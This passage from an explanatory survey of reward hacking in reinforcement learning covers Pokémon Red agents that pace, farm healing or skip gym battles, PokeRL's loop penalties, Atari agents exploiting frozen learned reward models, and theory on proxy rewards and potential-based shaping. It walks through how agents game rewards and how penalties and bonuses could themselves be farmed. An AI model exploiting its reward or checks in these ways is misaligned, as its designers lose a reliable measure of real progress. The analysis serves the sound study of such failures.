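Agents playing in parallel often ended up in very different parts of the story, which made the training data too varied for the policy to improve. This delayed the project for months. The solution, described in *The Swarm*, was to save the game whenever an agent completed a required objective and have every other agent continue from that save.

This also makes a rare success much more useful. If 100 agents each have a 2% chance of beating Misty in a given period, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. When one does, all 100 continue with her badge.

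The disadvantage is that the policy can move on without learning to beat her reliably. The researchers acknowledge that their agents may not generalise, and they clear the saved progress each time an agent wins the game. According to *Pokémon Battling*, about half of the game's objectives involve battles, but an agent can finish the game without being taught to battle.

### What the scripts did for the agent

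The environment also performs some actions for the agent. It throws away ordinary items when the bag is full, so there is always room for the ones the story requires, and it provides unlimited money, because a player who runs out at the wrong time can get permanently stuck. Other scripts teach and use Surf, which lets the player cross water, and solve the boulder-pushing puzzles.

The researchers have since removed several scripts, including ones that gave the player's Pokémon the highest possible stats, turned off wild battles, and put drinks in the bag when the agent entered the department store. They also removed the scripts that taught Cut and used it automatically. So reinforcement learning can get past the tree that stopped the other project's agents, at least with this project's extra rewards and shared progress.

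The agent has finished the game with the help of scripts. Rubinstein and colleagues report that it also won with each script removed individually, but they had not yet managed a stable run with every script turned off. They take the individual wins as evidence that the agent could win without any scripts. That doesn't quite follow, because an agent might cope with a full bag or with limited money but not with both.

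A later reinforcement-learning project, *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026), had much smaller goals. It trained agents to leave the player's house, find the tall grass outside town and win the first battle against the rival. All three tasks come before the parcel delivery, where both 2025 projects usually started their agents.

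## Pokémon Red, 2026: loops, button spam and penalties against them

The 2025 agents farmed healing and skipped gym battles, but at least they left the first town. In Mudireddy and Patibandla's PokeRL, early agents often paced between two tiles or pressed the same button repeatedly. After the researchers added penalties for repetition, loops became much rarer, but it is harder to tell whether the agents also got better at the game.

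### Three tasks and their rewards

PokeRL splits the opening of the game into three tasks, each with its own saved starting point. The agents learned with PPO and a discount factor of γ = 0.999.

| Task | Starting point | Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the house | upstairs bedroom | get outdoors | about 65% after 150,000 steps |
| Reach tall grass | outside the front door | enter the grass or trigger Professor Oak's scripted event | about 60% by 500,000 steps |
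| Beat the rival | start of the battle, with a fixed Pokémon | win | about 50% after 500,000 steps |

These are the main rewards:

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moves to a new tile | 1 |
| Visits a position for the first time | 0.5 |
| Moves at all | 0.2 × distance in tiles |
| Reaches a large unexplored region | 2 |
| Moves to a new map | 10 |
| Enters a map for the first time in the episode | 5 |
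| Enters tall grass | 20 |
| Starts a battle | 10 |
| Catches a Pokémon or wins the rival battle | 50 |

The reward for distance is the weak point because it doesn't depend on where the agent goes. Stepping back onto the tile it has just left earns 0.2, like any other step. The bicycle that rode in circles, by contrast, earned nothing for half of each lap.

Without a time limit, pacing forever would be worth 0.2/(1 − 0.999) = 200. Entering the grass is worth 20 and ends the episode. The agent also earns up to 1.7 for each new tile on the way there, but it can pace first and collect those rewards later. Suppose the whole walk, including the grass, is worth 70. Delaying it by one step reduces its value by 0.1%, or 0.07, while a step of pacing earns 0.2. The agent would earn the most by pacing until the time limit is close and then setting off, but it can't see a clock, so it may never go.

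The reward of 10 for moving to a new map could be an even bigger problem, depending on how the program applies it. Entering a map for the first time has a separate reward, so the 10 might be for every change of map. If so, an agent could earn 10 each time it walked in or out through its front door. The paper doesn't report any agent doing this.

### What the agents did

The two-tile pacing was an exploit because each step earned a little reward. Other agents ended up mostly pressing A, opening the menu with Start, or pressing nothing. Before the countermeasures, 32.1% of actions were presses of A and 28.4% did nothing. One agent learned to save the game after coming downstairs. None of these other behaviors earns a listed reward, so these agents were probably stuck rather than exploiting anything.

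Part of the cause was a mistake in the environment. According to Mudireddy and Patibandla, the first press of a direction button in Pokémon Red turns the character and the second moves it. Their program had sent only one press per action, so the agent turned in place. An agent that rarely moves has little reason to choose the direction buttons over A. The researchers fixed this by sending two presses for each movement.

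They also tried rewarding only rare events, which would have removed the incentive to pace. The returns then fluctuated wildly, and the agents didn't improve.

### How the penalties work

After each action, the program runs four checks:

1. It adds one to the visit count of the agent's current tile. Above three visits in an episode, the agent gets a small penalty, and above five a larger one.
2. It searches the last 20 actions for a repeating pattern, such as A and B in turn or another cycle of two actions. Repeated detections bring a penalty, and breaking out of the pattern brings a small bonus.
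3. It compares the agent's position with the last several positions. If the agent keeps returning to within a small radius of an earlier one, it gets a penalty.
4. It counts how many times in a row the agent has pressed A, pressed B or stayed in place. The penalty is 0.1 after three in a row, with another 0.2 beyond five. If the last several actions include at least four different ones, the agent gets a tiny bonus.

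Most of the penalties are between 0.02 and 0.2. The researchers first tried penalties about ten times larger, which made returns highly negative and caused training to collapse. An untrained agent constantly repeats itself, so with penalties of 0.2 to 2, nearly everything it tried would lose reward. A single step onto a familiar tile could take away more reward than a new tile gives.

If the loop penalties are too small, an agent can still gain reward by pacing. The researchers don't give the size of each penalty, but a pacing agent can trigger the first three checks at once. If each check subtracts 0.02 per step, the agent still gains 0.14, but if each subtracts 0.2, it loses 0.4.

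An agent can get around the checks altogether by walking laps of a longer route, such as a 50-tile circuit. It doesn't alternate between two actions, most of its recent positions are well behind it, and the first three visits to each tile aren't penalized. Three laps earn 30 for distance alone, which is more than the reward for the grass.

The researchers used two other countermeasures besides penalties. They removed Start and Select from the agent's actions, leaving the four directions, A, B and the option to press nothing. They also gave the agent a visited mask, an extra image that marks the tiles it has visited on the current map. They took the idea from Rubinstein's whole-game project. *Observations* reports that without such a mask, that project's agent was more likely to revisit the same areas and never progress.

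Mudireddy and Patibandla say that the 2025 paper by Pleines and colleagues uses a mask of 72 × 80 pixels and a reward function with more than 25 components. The paper itself describes a 48 × 48 mask and four rewards. Mudireddy and Patibandla may have confused it with Rubinstein's project, which used many more rewards based on knowledge of the game.

### The results

| Measure | Before | After | What changed |
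|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a loop | 41.2% | 4.7% | loop penalties |
| Movement as a share of all actions | 27.2% | 68.2% | streak penalties, Start and Select removed |
| Share of the town visited | 12% | 41% | visited mask |
| Different tiles visited per episode | 34.2 | 48.1 | visited mask |
| Steps per different tile | 4.8 | 3.1 | visited mask |

Removing Start and Select can't explain much of the increase in movement. Together with B, they made up 12.3% of actions at first. Even if B had accounted for none of that, removing them and keeping the other actions in the same proportions would have raised movement only to 31%. The streak penalties probably caused most of the remaining increase, along with any fix to the movement controls made between the two measurements.

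The researchers also report that the entropy of the agent's choices, which measures how varied they are, rose from 1.21 to 1.82 bits. This doesn't fit their other figures. With 32.1% A, 28.4% no button and 27.2% movement, the entropy would have been at least 1.9 bits, even if the agent had moved in only one direction and used only one other button. The agent's choices may therefore have become less varied, though it chose to walk far more often.

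The figures for the mask are also inconsistent. If 34.2 tiles are 12% of the town, it has about 285 tiles, but if 48.1 tiles are 41% of it, it has about 117. All three measures favour the mask, but the 41% increase in the number of different tiles is a safer estimate of its effect than the change in coverage, which more than tripled.

A more basic weakness of the loop result is that it measures behavior the agent was penalized for in training. An episode counts as a loop if the agent visits one tile more than 10 times or triggers the pattern detector more than 20 times, and both are penalized. The drop from 41.2% to 4.7%, measured over 1,000 episodes each, is strong evidence that the agent learned to avoid the penalties but much weaker evidence that it plays better, because the agent on the 50-tile circuit wouldn't count as looping until its eleventh lap.

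The researchers don't compare task success with and without the penalties, so the effect of the penalties on success is unclear. Their success rates suggest that loops were no longer the main obstacle. The agent failed to reach the grass in about 40% of episodes, and if it looped in only about 5% of episodes, most failures must have had another cause.

### Do fewer loops mean more success?

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for language-model agents, defining a loop as repeating an earlier tool call and getting the same result. Its agent failed in 85% of runs with a loop and 68% of runs without one. Training with a penalty for looping actions cut the share of tasks with a loop from 57.3% to 15.0% but did not raise the success rate, which went from 25.1% to 24.7%.

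The agent may have looped because it was already lost, in which case the penalty removed only a symptom. Chen and colleagues had more success with a method that also gives the agent an alternative. For each looping action, they found the first different action that later broke the loop and trained the model to prefer it. This barely changed the success rate of the same model, but raised a larger model's rate from 37.7% to 44.8%.

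A penalty alone can help when the task is mostly searching. Dupty, Guo and colleagues trained two agents on household tasks in a text game, with and without a penalty for each step that led to an observation already seen in the episode (*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, 2026). The penalty was a fortieth of the reward for success.

| Measure, in familiar rooms | No penalty | Penalty |
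|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Episodes in which the agent found the object it needed | 76.6% | 87.5% |

The penalised agent also completed considerably more tasks. An agent looking for an object in a house makes progress by seeing new things, and so, roughly, does an agent looking for tall grass, but an agent in a Pokémon battle does not.

Dupty and colleagues' method has no bonus for novelty, so the most an agent can get from this part of the reward is zero. But the program checks whether an observation is new by exact text matching, which they note wouldn't be enough where the same state can look different each time. If the method compared screens this way in Pokémon Red, an agent could avoid the penalty for a while by standing next to the animated flowers that distracted Whidden's agent.

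### Farming the anti-loop bonuses

Unlike that method, PokeRL gives bonuses for good behaviour as well as penalties, and an agent might be able to farm the bonuses. It has to start a pattern before it can collect the bonus for breaking one, so it could alternate between A and B until the detector responds, do something else, and begin again. This would increase its total reward if the bonus is larger than the penalties along the way, but PokeRL doesn't report their sizes.

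The bonus for varied buttons is easier to collect. An agent that repeatedly walks up, right, down and left circles four tiles using four different actions, so it earns the bonus on top of 0.2 per step for distance. The pattern detector, as described, would miss this loop because it only checks for cycles of two actions. The visit count would penalize the loop from the fourth lap, after 12 steps without a penalty.

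The researchers don't report either exploit, and the low loop rate suggests neither was common. Still, both depend on rewards the researchers added to stop loops.

Dropping the reward for distance would be simpler. The agent already earns 1.5 for each new tile, so it would still have a reason to explore, and pacing would earn nothing. Another option is to forbid the agent from immediately reversing its last move, a rule described in *The Irrational Machine* (2025). This prevents two-tile pacing under any reward function, though the agent could still walk around the square.

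### When repetition is useful

Players of Pokémon Red often have good reason to press the same button repeatedly, since pressing A advances conversations and selects attacks. If a conversation takes ten presses and the two streak penalties add up, the agent loses 0.1 for each of the fourth and fifth presses and 0.3 for each of the last five. The total is 1.7, as much as it can earn for a new tile. Mudireddy and Patibandla mention that a person may have to help their agent through dialogue during testing. They don't attribute this to the penalties, but the penalties could be part of the reason.

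Pacing can be useful too. Pleines and colleagues explain that wild Pokémon appear at random in grass and that defeating them earns experience. A player can train a weak team by walking back and forth in the same patch, but PokeRL's agent would start to lose reward on its fourth visit to a tile. This penalty hardly matters when the episode ends at the first patch of grass, but it would in a longer game.

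A better detector would check whether the repeated action still changes anything. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts how often an agent has taken the same action in the same state. It leaves the step number and the agent's growing history out of the state because they change even in a loop. In Pokémon, this method could flag an agent that keeps pressing A at a wall but not one that presses A through a conversation, since the text keeps changing. To avoid flagging the agent training in the grass, the state would also have to include something like its Pokémon's experience points.

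Removing the Start button prevents an agent from using Cut, which the player uses through the Start menu. This problem doesn't show up in any of the three tasks, but *The Pokémon Environment* lists Cut, Surf and Strength among the moves needed to finish the game. Without the button, an agent can't cut down the tree in front of the third gym, even if it has Misty's badge and a Pokémon that knows the move.

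## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists the main cases, from the bicycle in 1998 to the Pokémon Red agents of 2026. Looping for reward is also a kind of farming, so "loop" here refers only to cases where the agent repeated the same short path.

| Case | What earned reward | What the agent did | Exploit | What made the reward collectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle (1998) | riding towards the goal | rode in circles | loop | riding away cost nothing |
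| Soccer robot (1990s) | touching the ball | vibrated beside it | farming | losing contact cost nothing |
| CoastRunners (2016) | hitting targets | circled in a lagoon | loop | the targets reappeared |
| Boat race on a grid (2017) | entering arrow tiles | stepped on and off one tile | loop | backing out cost no more than any other step |
| StarCraft II (2019) | damaging enemies | let shields recover, then attacked again | farming | the shields grew back |
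| NetHack score (2021) | mostly kills | stayed on the first level | farming | new monsters kept appearing |
| Minecraft (2022) | obtaining a crafting table | obtained a phantom table | event skipping | the program checked only the inventory |
| NetHack Oracle (2023) | standing beside the Oracle | hallucinated the Oracle | event skipping | the program checked only appearances |
| Pokémon Red, screens (2023) | new screens | watched flowers and water | farming | animations produced new pictures |
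| Pokémon Red, healing (2025) | recovering health | let wild Pokémon hurt its team | farming | losing health cost nothing |
| Pokémon Red, events (2025) | any story event | passed Misty by | event skipping | easier events earned the same |
| Pokémon Red, movement (2026) | distance moved | paced between two tiles | loop | steps in any direction counted |

### Four conditions

The most common condition, met in eight of the twelve cases, is that the agent can collect reward from the same source more than once. The flower case is borderline, because each picture earned a reward only once but there were a great many pictures. The three event-skipping cases don't meet the condition, since a crafting table, the Oracle and each story event earn their reward only once.

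Designers can create a repeatable source of reward by rewarding gains and ignoring losses, as they did with the bicycle, the soccer robot and healing in Pokémon Red. The game can also replenish the source, as in CoastRunners and NetHack. In those two games, the agent loses nothing that the designer could penalize, so a designer who checked only for unpenalized losses would have approved both reward functions. Penalizing losses can also cause unwanted behavior, as it did when Whidden's agent began to avoid Pokémon Centers.

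Another suspected condition for an exploit, that the true goal lies beyond the agent's effective horizon, isn't necessary. In the 2026 Pokémon Red experiments, the front door is a short walk from the bedroom, well within the agent's horizon of 1,000 steps, and early agents still paced. A goal beyond the horizon does explain some choices well, such as picking Charmander because it was one step closer.

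A distant goal isn't enough to cause an exploit either. Brock was far beyond the horizon of the baseline agent that Pleines and colleagues trained, yet the agent nearly always beat him. Baker and colleagues report that people playing Minecraft often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. With their discount factor of γ = 0.999, a reward that far away keeps about 0.005% of its value. Their better agent still found some diamonds, because the intermediate rewards and what it had learned from human players got it close enough for the diamond reward to influence its learning.

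The last condition is that the program that detects progress measures a proxy for it. This is loosely true of every shaped bonus. Read strictly, the condition requires that the program record an event that didn't happen, which covers only the phantom table, the hallucinated Oracle and, arguably, the flowers, where a changed picture was counted as a new place. The boat did hit its targets and Bulbasaur did recover, so a more accurate detector would have changed nothing in those cases.

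### When an exploit is worth more

Suppose an exploit earns a bonus b every k steps for as long as the agent likes. The goal is d steps away, and V is what the agent can expect to earn from the moment it arrives, including the goal's own reward. A is the discounted value of any bonuses it collects on the way. The exploit is the better choice when

b × γᵏ/(1 − γᵏ) > A + γᵈ × V

If a cycle is short compared with the effective horizon, the left side is roughly the bonus per step multiplied by the horizon:

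(b/k) × 1/(1 − γ)

The invented CoastRunners lagoon earned 0.06 points per step. With γ = 0.999 this rule gives 60, close to the exact value of 58.5.

The inequality shows why raising the discount factor can either help or hurt. If the episode ends at the goal, the right side levels off as γ approaches 1, because the agent can collect only a limited amount of reward on the way. The left side grows without limit. Repeating a bonus forever without penalty will therefore earn more than reaching the goal once γ is close enough to 1, however small the bonus and however large the goal reward. A time limit caps the left side, but the exploit may still earn more if the episode is long.

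For event skipping, the left side is the reward the agent could earn in the same time by doing something else, such as exploring new tiles or fighting easier trainers instead of pursuing Misty's badge.

### Exploits that earn more and exploits that earn less

Only some of these agents were maximising a bad reward, though people often describe them all that way. Others earned less than they could have under the reward function they had, because their training had stalled. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) notes in passing that not all well-known examples are optimal under the proxy, the reward the agent trains on.

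| Case | Exploit compared with proper play, under the stated reward | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | earns more | OpenAI reported that a normal race can't score as high |
| Pokémon Red, movement | earns more until near the time limit | the published reward list |
| Bicycle | probably earns more | a one-sided bonus, but no published totals |
| Pokémon Red, healing | earns more than the agents' other play | estimate below |
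| Boat race on a grid | earns the same | 50 points either way |
| Minecraft | earns less | about 6 points at most, against 40 |
| NetHack score | earns far less than expert play, perhaps more than a weak player's descent | human scores, invented survival odds |
| NetHack Oracle | earns the same per success | the relative success rates of ideal play are unknown |
| StarCraft II, flowers, Misty | unclear | no reward totals |

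In the results Pleines and colleagues published, the Bulbasaur agents completed about 6 fewer events and visited about 2,500 fewer tiles per episode with the healing reward than without it. Each of these losses lowered their reward by about 12.5, for a total of 25, but the agents also healed about 390 more times. Farming therefore earned more reward overall if the average recovery earned more than 0.064, the reward for restoring 2.6% of one Pokémon's full health. A single turn of Leech Seed restores about that much or more, and a visit to a Pokémon Center can restore far more. So farming very probably earned more than the play these agents learned without the healing reward. It is harder to say whether it also earned more than expert play.

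In NetHack, expert players earn millions of points, so camping is nowhere near the best policy for the score. But an agent that dies soon after going downstairs can't play like an expert, and camping may be the best it can do until it gets better at surviving.

If the exploit earns more than proper play, the designer has to change the reward, the discount factor or the game, because a better learning algorithm would only find the exploit sooner. If the exploit earns less, the reward can stay as it is, but the agent needs experience of proper play. Demonstrations or starting some episodes further along can provide it. For example, the Minecraft agent that was first trained specifically on early play was never misled by the phantom table. Fixing the glitch should also help, because it removes the distraction. In the grid boat race, where the exploit and proper play earn the same, a small change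 to the reward would be enough.

A designer can often tell the two apart by recording a person playing properly, adding up the discounted reward the agent would have received for the same play, and comparing that total with what the agent earns. Pleines and colleagues recorded 30 human playthroughs that would have suited this test, but they published counts of events, tiles and heals instead of returns. A designer can also start training from a policy that already plays properly. If the agent drifts back to the exploit, the exploit probably earns more reward.

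### Learned rewards with the same problem

Hand-written rewards are one possible cause of these exploits. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without a hand-written reward. The agent first imitated an expert. A person, or more often a program standing in for one, then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of play and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned to assign rewards that agreed with these choices, and the agent trained on those rewards.

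To test the learned rewards, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward models were still being updated with new comparisons. The new agents' reward from the model rose steeply while their game scores collapsed. The exploit earned more of the model's reward than the play it replaced, so the agents were not stuck in a local optimum.

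Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe two of these agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there. In Private Eye, it paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which may mean the model also rewarded near misses.

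Human judges made similar errors. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so an agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, a judge tried to help the agent by marking down deaths, but the agent became passive. Ibarz and colleagues call the results of such attempts "reward pits" because they trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

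So an agent can get stuck beside the goal even when no one wrote a bonus for being there. Like the hand-built rewards, these learned ones are given for steps on the way to the goal.

### Treating means as ends

Marklund and colleagues analyse this mathematically, distinguishing terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which help them reach something else. The true reward r covers only terminal goals. The value V\* of a state also includes the rewards that a perfect player could expect to earn later from there, measured relative to that player's long-run average. The top rung of the ladder gives no reward itself but has a high value because the key is close.

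A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if, apart from its scale and a constant, it is a blend:

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V\*

The number β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation. The agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting, so a short horizon can't cause what follows.

Their example has three states:

1. In the common state, the reward is 0. If the agent tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε on each step.
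2. At the instrumental goal, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal.
3. At the terminal goal, the reward is a large number M. The agent then goes back to the common state.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. An agent that always moves on spends most of its time waiting in the common state and earns an average of 0.97 per step. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

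Suppose the proxy gives 5 for each step at the instrumental goal, a twentieth of the reward at the terminal goal. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, while one that moves on earns only about 1.03 because it rarely gets back. The best policy under the proxy is therefore the worst under the true reward. In this example, any proxy reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal causes this failure.

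The required degree of conflation is just as small. From the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97 and the terminal goal about 99, since the two are one step apart. A blend of just over 2% value and 98% true reward is enough to make the agent stop short of the terminal goal. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that for any fixed degree of conflation above zero, the agent ends up with the worst possible average once M is large enough and ε small enough.

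They also show how ordinary reward learning can produce this blend. Suppose people choose between two moves by considering where each one leads, as a chess player would. The standard method assumes they consider only the reward earned within the clip. With unlimited comparisons of single moves that link all the states, the method then learns the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, with ε at 0.01, this causes the worst outcome whenever M is above about 1.01.

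This may not be quite what happened in the Atari experiments. Ibarz and colleagues had only one run per game with human judges, so the models they chose as the best of several runs presumably learned from the program, which compared clips by their actual game scores and gave no credit in advance. They point instead to poor timing. Their models matched the true score less closely over short stretches than over long ones, and an agent can exploit that. For example, part of the reward for getting the key could have spread to the steps just before, which would also make it worth staying on the top rung.

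The value function is also the ideal potential for potential-based shaping, but shaping rewards the agent for changes in value, while a conflated reward gives it the value itself on every step. An agent that stays on the top rung gains no value, so potential-based shaping without discounting would give it no reward.

Klissarov and colleagues came close to this problem in NetHack. Their language-model reward credits events likely to lead to discoveries, such as opening a door, which makes it more like a value function. They describe this as a strength, but the agent stayed out of loops only because they reduced the reward for repeated messages.

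According to Marklund and colleagues, a game is vulnerable when the agent can't often visit its highly rewarding states but can often visit states that are valuable but unrewarding. CoastRunners fits this description because the boat can finish a race only once but can hit the same targets repeatedly. Healing in Pokémon Red also fits. The phantom crafting table doesn't, because it gave a reward only once, and neither does the hallucinated Oracle. The analysis therefore explains farming much better than event skipping. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact blend of reward and value.

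### When a proxy can't be hacked

Skalse and colleagues ask a more general question, which is whether a proxy can be safe whatever the agent learns. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the expected return under the true reward function and J₂ is the expected return under the proxy, an agent that switches from policy π′ to policy π improves its proxy return but gets worse at the real task.

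The main theorem in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, then either they rank all policies identically or at least one of them gives every policy the same return. Therefore, no useful simplification of the true reward is unhackable on this set.

A policy's return depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are these discounted visit counts, and each reward function as a slope that rises steadily in one direction. When the proxy and intended rewards rise in different directions, some change in policy always increases the return under one and decreases it under the other. This is true even among policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy,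 because there is still room to move between them.

A proxy can be unhackable if the agent has only a limited list of policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth a reward of 1. If the robot can only choose which rooms to clean, a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. One that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

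Even the safe proxy becomes hackable if the agent can choose at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, while cleaning only the attic half the time, and nothing otherwise, has a proxy value and a true value of 0.5. The proxy therefore ranks the second policy higher, even though its true value is lower.

For game-playing agents, the theorem implies that almost any shaped bonus misranks some pair of policies. Potential-based shaping, with the potential set to zero where episodes end, is an exception because it leaves the ranking unchanged. But Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". An agent may never find a misranked pair, and the pair may not matter, since the two policies might differ very little or both be useless. The definition of hackability also counts cases where the proxy undervalues a strong strategy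 that the agent would never have discovered.

In Pokémon Red, the same four rewards usually got the agent to Cerulean City with Squirtle but never with Bulbasaur. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, because a misranked pair exists in both cases.

### Are these cases representative?

Researchers retell stories about agents that fail in funny ways and give less attention to agents that learn what they were supposed to, so a list of these failures could make reward shaping seem far more dangerous than it is. OpenAI Five, for example, had many shaped bonuses and beat the world champions.

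The objection applies fully to Dharna and colleagues, who selected their 26 anecdotes for being surprising. Nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened, so their collection can't show how common unexpected behaviour is in modern AI, though they call it commonplace.

Their collection does offer better evidence that the events took place. The scientists involved gave new firsthand accounts of 16 of the 26 anecdotes, and most of the others come from the researchers' own publications or interviews. Details can still change when a case is retold. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in the NetHack challenge learned to camp on the early levels, but the organisers had reported this behaviour in only two of the four neural finalists and had described it as intentional.

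Experiments that report every run give a better idea of how often agents exploit a reward. Pleines and colleagues trained 14 versions of their Pokémon Red agent five times each and published the results of every run. Seven versions, or 35 runs, combined the healing reward with the normal exploration reward. In each of three of these versions, at least one run farmed healing. At least four of the five Bulbasaur runs also did, judging by how much their heal counts varied. In total, at least seven of the 35 runs, or one in five, farmed healing.

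Other experiments found higher rates under conditions that made exploits more likely. When Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the reward model, three of the nine Atari games went badly wrong, but they saw no persistent exploits when the comparisons continued. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which agents hacked the reward in five of nine settings, though the researchers had built the proxy rewards to test whether they would fail.

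None of these figures is a general failure rate for reward shaping, since each depends on a few games and on what the researchers chose to test. But the choice of games and tests can't explain the comparisons in which researchers changed one thing and the agents' behaviour changed as a result. The Bulbasaur agents stopped farming when they no longer got a reward for healing, and the NetHack agents could no longer succeed by hallucinating once the check ruled it out.

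## Which repairs worked, and at what cost

Deleting the healing reward stopped the Bulbasaur agents from farming it, but every agent trained without it also stopped visiting Pokémon Centers. Other repairs have drawbacks too, and researchers have tested several of them only on a simulated robot or a small grid.

### Potential-based shaping on a running robot

The 1999 theorem guarantees that potential-based bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, but not that they help. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared them with ordinary bonuses by training a simulated humanoid robot to run. All the agents learned with PPO and earned the same basic rewards, mainly for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. One group also earned bonuses at every time step for staying upright, holding the body at a height of 0.6 metres and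 keeping the legs symmetrical. Another group used the same three quantities as potentials, so its agents gained reward when these improved and lost reward when they worsened.

The potentials barely sped up learning, but they made the final score more consistent. Its variance across ten runs was 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct bonuses. The potentials also distorted the running less. Agents with direct bonuses kept their bodies at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the height the bonuses rewarded, while agents with potentials settled at 0.639 metres.

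The researchers then varied the weight of each bonus from a tenth of its normal value to ten times. When direct bonuses were weighted heavily, the agents ran worse in order to collect them, especially the bonus for staying upright, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Potentials were much less sensitive to changes in weight. That lower sensitivity would also be useful in games, where a tenfold change in the reward for new tiles ruined the Pokémon Red agent.

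However, Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the potentials made training unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus while the agent still discounted its return with γ = 0.99. Over an endless run, these bonuses add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The first term is harmless, as before. The second is the direct bonus at 1% of its original strength, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. A bonus this small did no visible harm to the robot, but multiplying the potential by 100 would restore the bonus to full strength.

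### The constant in the potential

With discounting, even a step forward can lose reward, as the step from position 150 did in the 200-step corridor. A new agent's estimates usually start near zero, so after one such step it would rate moving forward below any action it hadn't tried yet.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest adding a constant to the potential everywhere except where the episode ends. This leaves the best policy alone and moves the reward for every other step by the same amount. Here is what it does in the corridor:

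| Potential | Forward from 150 | Back from 150 | Forward from 10 | Back from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.89 | −1.09 |
| Position − 150 | +0.99 | −0.99 | +2.39 | +0.41 |
| Position − 200 | +1.49 | −0.49 | +2.89 | +0.91 |

Stepping forward always earns 1.98 more than stepping back, so an agent that has tried both actions will choose correctly. The sign of the reward matters when the agent has tried only one of them. Subtracting 150 from the potential gives the right signs at position 150 but rewards a step back from position 10. Müller and Kudenko show that no continuous potential can avoid this problem entirely, because some small enough change will always get a reward with the wrong sign.

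In one example, a 25 × 25 grid, the potential is the optimal value of each state, supposedly the best possible guidance. For an agent that keeps a table of estimates, changing the starting estimates has the same effect as shifting the potential. With starting estimates of −1 or 1, the agent hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. With starting estimates of 0, it learned quickly, though its performance took longer to settle.

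The shift can cause problems at the end of an episode, where the potential has to stay at zero. With "position − 150" in the corridor, the agent loses 49 on the final step into the goal, before the goal's own reward is added, so it may at first learn to avoid the goal. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where the agent has to tell good endings from bad ones.

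### Bonuses that depend on the past

The original theorem covers only potentials that depend on the current state, but a novelty bonus depends on where the agent has already been, sometimes in earlier episodes. Extending the theorem to such bonuses has proved difficult. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recount that a 2015 method appeared to turn any ordinary reward function into a safe bonus, but other researchers proved in 2022 that its guarantee held only for the first action of an episode. Those researchers proposed fading the bonus to zero during training instead, which is safe but removes its guidance in the later stages.

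Forbes and colleagues prove that a potential can depend on the agent's whole history, and give methods for converting existing novelty bonuses into this form. They tested the methods on two small problems, fetching a key to open a door and walking along a cliff. The converted bonuses kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and in some cases sped up training. The proof doesn't cover bonuses that depend on what the agent will do later, which excludes most rewards for keeping its options open.

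These problems are far smaller than Pokémon Red. There, the reward of 0.005 per new tile could be replaced with a potential of 0.005 times the number of visited tiles, with γ kept at 0.997. After 2,000 tiles, about as many as the human players visited, the potential would be 10. A step onto a new tile would then give 0.997 × 10.005 − 10, or about −0.025, and a step onto an old one would give −0.030. The new tile would still be better by 0.005, but both steps would carry a much larger penalty, which would probably make the difference harder to learn from.

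A more basic reason game designers seldom use potential-based shaping may be that it preserves the best policy for the game's own reward, so the game needs a reward the agent can reach. In the 2025 Pokémon Red experiments, the researchers invented all four rewards, and no agent came close to finishing the game. If the researchers had made all four potential-based, every policy would have had the same return and the agent would have had nothing to learn. They would first have had to choose which rewards to treat as goals, perhaps the story events, and convert only the others.

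### One reward per milestone

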